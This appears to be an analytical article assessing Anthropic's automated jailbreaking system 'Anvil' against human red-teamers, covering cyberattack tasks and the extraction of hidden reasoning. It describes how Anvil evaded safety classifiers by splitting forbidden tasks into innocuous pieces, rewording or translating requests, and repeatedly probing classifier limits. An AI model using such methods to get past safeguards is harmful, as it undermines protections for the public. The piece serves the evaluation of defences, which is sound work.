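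Anvil got a protected version of Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. On ExploitBench, the hardest set, it needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task. When Anthropic switched the safeguards off to measure their effect, most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages, compared with between 1,000 and 10,000 with the safeguards on. The safeguards increased the number of messages needed by as much as 28-fold but seldom prevented the attacks.

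Anvil mostly either split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces or reworded and translated one request until the classifier let it through. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the classifier's limits. Most customers presumably don't behave like this, so a company that watches for the pattern and closes accounts could stop a real attacker well before message 2,800. A test that lets the attacker continue undisturbed measures the classifiers but not this protection.

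For the comparison with people, Anthropic invited outside experts to attack four models on six tasks, which makes 24 combinations.

| | Outside experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tried | 22 | 24 |
| Successes reported | 11 | 24 |
| Successes that met Anthropic's definition | 2 | 24 |

Anvil took between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed on a combination. It also completed other tasks, involving ExploitBench and the Firefox browser, that the experts had failed.

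Anthropic rejected nine of the experts' 11 successes after reading the records, because the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. The company counts an attack as a success only if the protected model carries out every step itself. This rule makes sense for testing a safeguard, which may have worked if another model did the forbidden part. But it is a poor way to measure danger, because a criminal has no reason to use only one model and could get the difficult planning from a protected model and the incriminating code from an unprotected one.

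The experts' score is 50% of the combinations they tried if the nine cases count, but only 9% if the rule excludes them. Anvil scores higher either way. But the comparison of skill is fair only if the experts knew before they started that using a helper model would disqualify them. Otherwise, some of them may have stopped because they thought they had finished the task.

Experts also struggled to find attacks that worked across many tasks. 智东西 reports that two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

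### Getting a model to reveal its reasoning

Anthropic's third comparison involved the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers often hide this text, partly because a rival could train its own model on it. The testers gave the target model problems in mathematics, science and programming, and tried to make it reveal its reasoning along with the solution. A leak counted as substantial if it passed a set threshold for completeness.

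| | Human experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | About 2.04 million | About 132,000 |
| Requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

Anvil thus needed about 1/235 as many requests as the experts to find its first leak. By the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed to find their first, it had succeeded on at least 38 of its 76 target problems. The worst leaks on each side were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage was that it was more efficient and covered more problems.

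The human side of this comparison was also partly automated. The experts took a little over 27 hours to find their first leak, averaging about one request per second, while people in Anthropic's public challenge sent 81 requests an hour. People can't type at the experts' rate for 27 hours, so the experts must have used scripts. The comparison is therefore between experts who wrote programs to send requests and a model that chose each successive request itself.

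The figure of 1/235 is also less exact than it looks, because it rests on one event for each side. Suppose that every request has a fixed chance of succeeding, and that the experts need *m* times as many requests as Anvil on average. The chance that they would take at least 235 times as many in a single comparison is then about:

*m* / (*m* + 235)

If the two sides were equally efficient (*m* = 1), this would happen about once in 236 comparisons, so Anvil's advantage is very probably real. But if Anvil were only six times as efficient, this would happen about once in 40 comparisons. The data fit an advantage anywhere from about six-fold to several thousand-fold.

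Anthropic then used Anvil to measure whether its defences were improving. It built a bank of 79 sessions, each combining a problem with a strategy that had worked before, which cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours. When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of old attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4% as it updated the classifiers, an apparent improvement of nearly 80-fold. But when Anvil could adapt, the number of requests it needed for half of its sessions to succeed rose only from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. This roughly three-fold improvement is probably a better guide to what a determined attacker would face.

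Anthropic also looked at real users' attempts to extract the reasoning. The success rate of these attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic had made other changes in the same period and does not attribute the whole drop to Anvil, but the drop suggests that defences that did better against Anvil also did better against real people.

Others have started to automate the repairs as well. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes an experiment, inspired by Anvil, in which an OpenAI model spent 12 hours retraining a small model whose refusals someone had removed. Harmful answers fell from 470 of 663 gradings to one. But refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348 gradings, above the limit Skye and Eam had set.

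### What each side had to work with

Anvil had tools that an ordinary jailbreaker lacks. Anthropic compared Anvil with its best earlier system, which could go back to a previous point in a conversation but could not probe the classifiers' scores or explore complex strategies. With a similar budget, the earlier system completed 75 of 124 cyberattack tasks and Anvil completed 118, so much of Anvil's strength seems to come from its tools. If the bounty participants could see only whether a classifier had blocked them, the 23 wins partly reflect the advantage of seeing the scores.

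Anvil's other advantage was that its attacker model ran with its safeguards switched off. When Anthropic switched them on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, most of them at the first request. A bounty participant who asked an ordinary version of Claude for help would presumably have been refused too. Anthropic has therefore compared an unrestricted Claude with people who didn't have one, but the most useful comparison for a developer might be with people who do.

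The blocked sessions suggest that a criminal cannot build a copy of Anvil just by buying access to Claude. They could use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, but such models are weaker than the best closed ones, and Anvil's success depends on the strength of the model behind it. An independent researcher who wants to check Anthropic's results has the same problem and would need the company's permission to use an unrestricted model.

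Independent checking is difficult in any case. Anthropic chose the questions, built the attacker, ran the bounties and judged the severity of the findings. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* pointed out in October that the company had presented no independent validation. Bounty participants can't easily provide any, because the rules of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* require a non-disclosure agreement. It forbids them to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak, even a fixed one, without the company's consent. The secrecy is reasonable when the questions are about biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the human submissions deserved higher marks.

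OpenAI also ran the comparison between GPT-Red and the contestants itself, although the scenarios came from Gray Swan's contest and software can check most of the results. Both companies have an interest in showing that their systems work, and Anthropic had a public goal to meet. But their incentives are mixed. Each of Anvil's successes is also a failure of Anthropic's safeguards, and a company that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to report that its own software had broken its defences in every pairing. This makes the direction of the results believable. The exact margins are more doubtful because they depend on severity scores and definitions that Anthropic chose.

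An outside judge could correct the scoring in these comparisons, but the goals would still be set in advance. The attackers had to extract answers to eight questions, complete certain cyberattacks, or change what an agent did with a particular email. In real campaigns, people also find problems nobody asked about, as they did when GPT-4o imitated a user's voice. The comparisons did not test whether GPT-Red or Anvil could do this, and people could not earn credit for it. A developer could test it by giving both sides the same product, the same access and a week to find whatever could go wrong. Judges from outside the company who did not know which reports came from people could then rank the findings.
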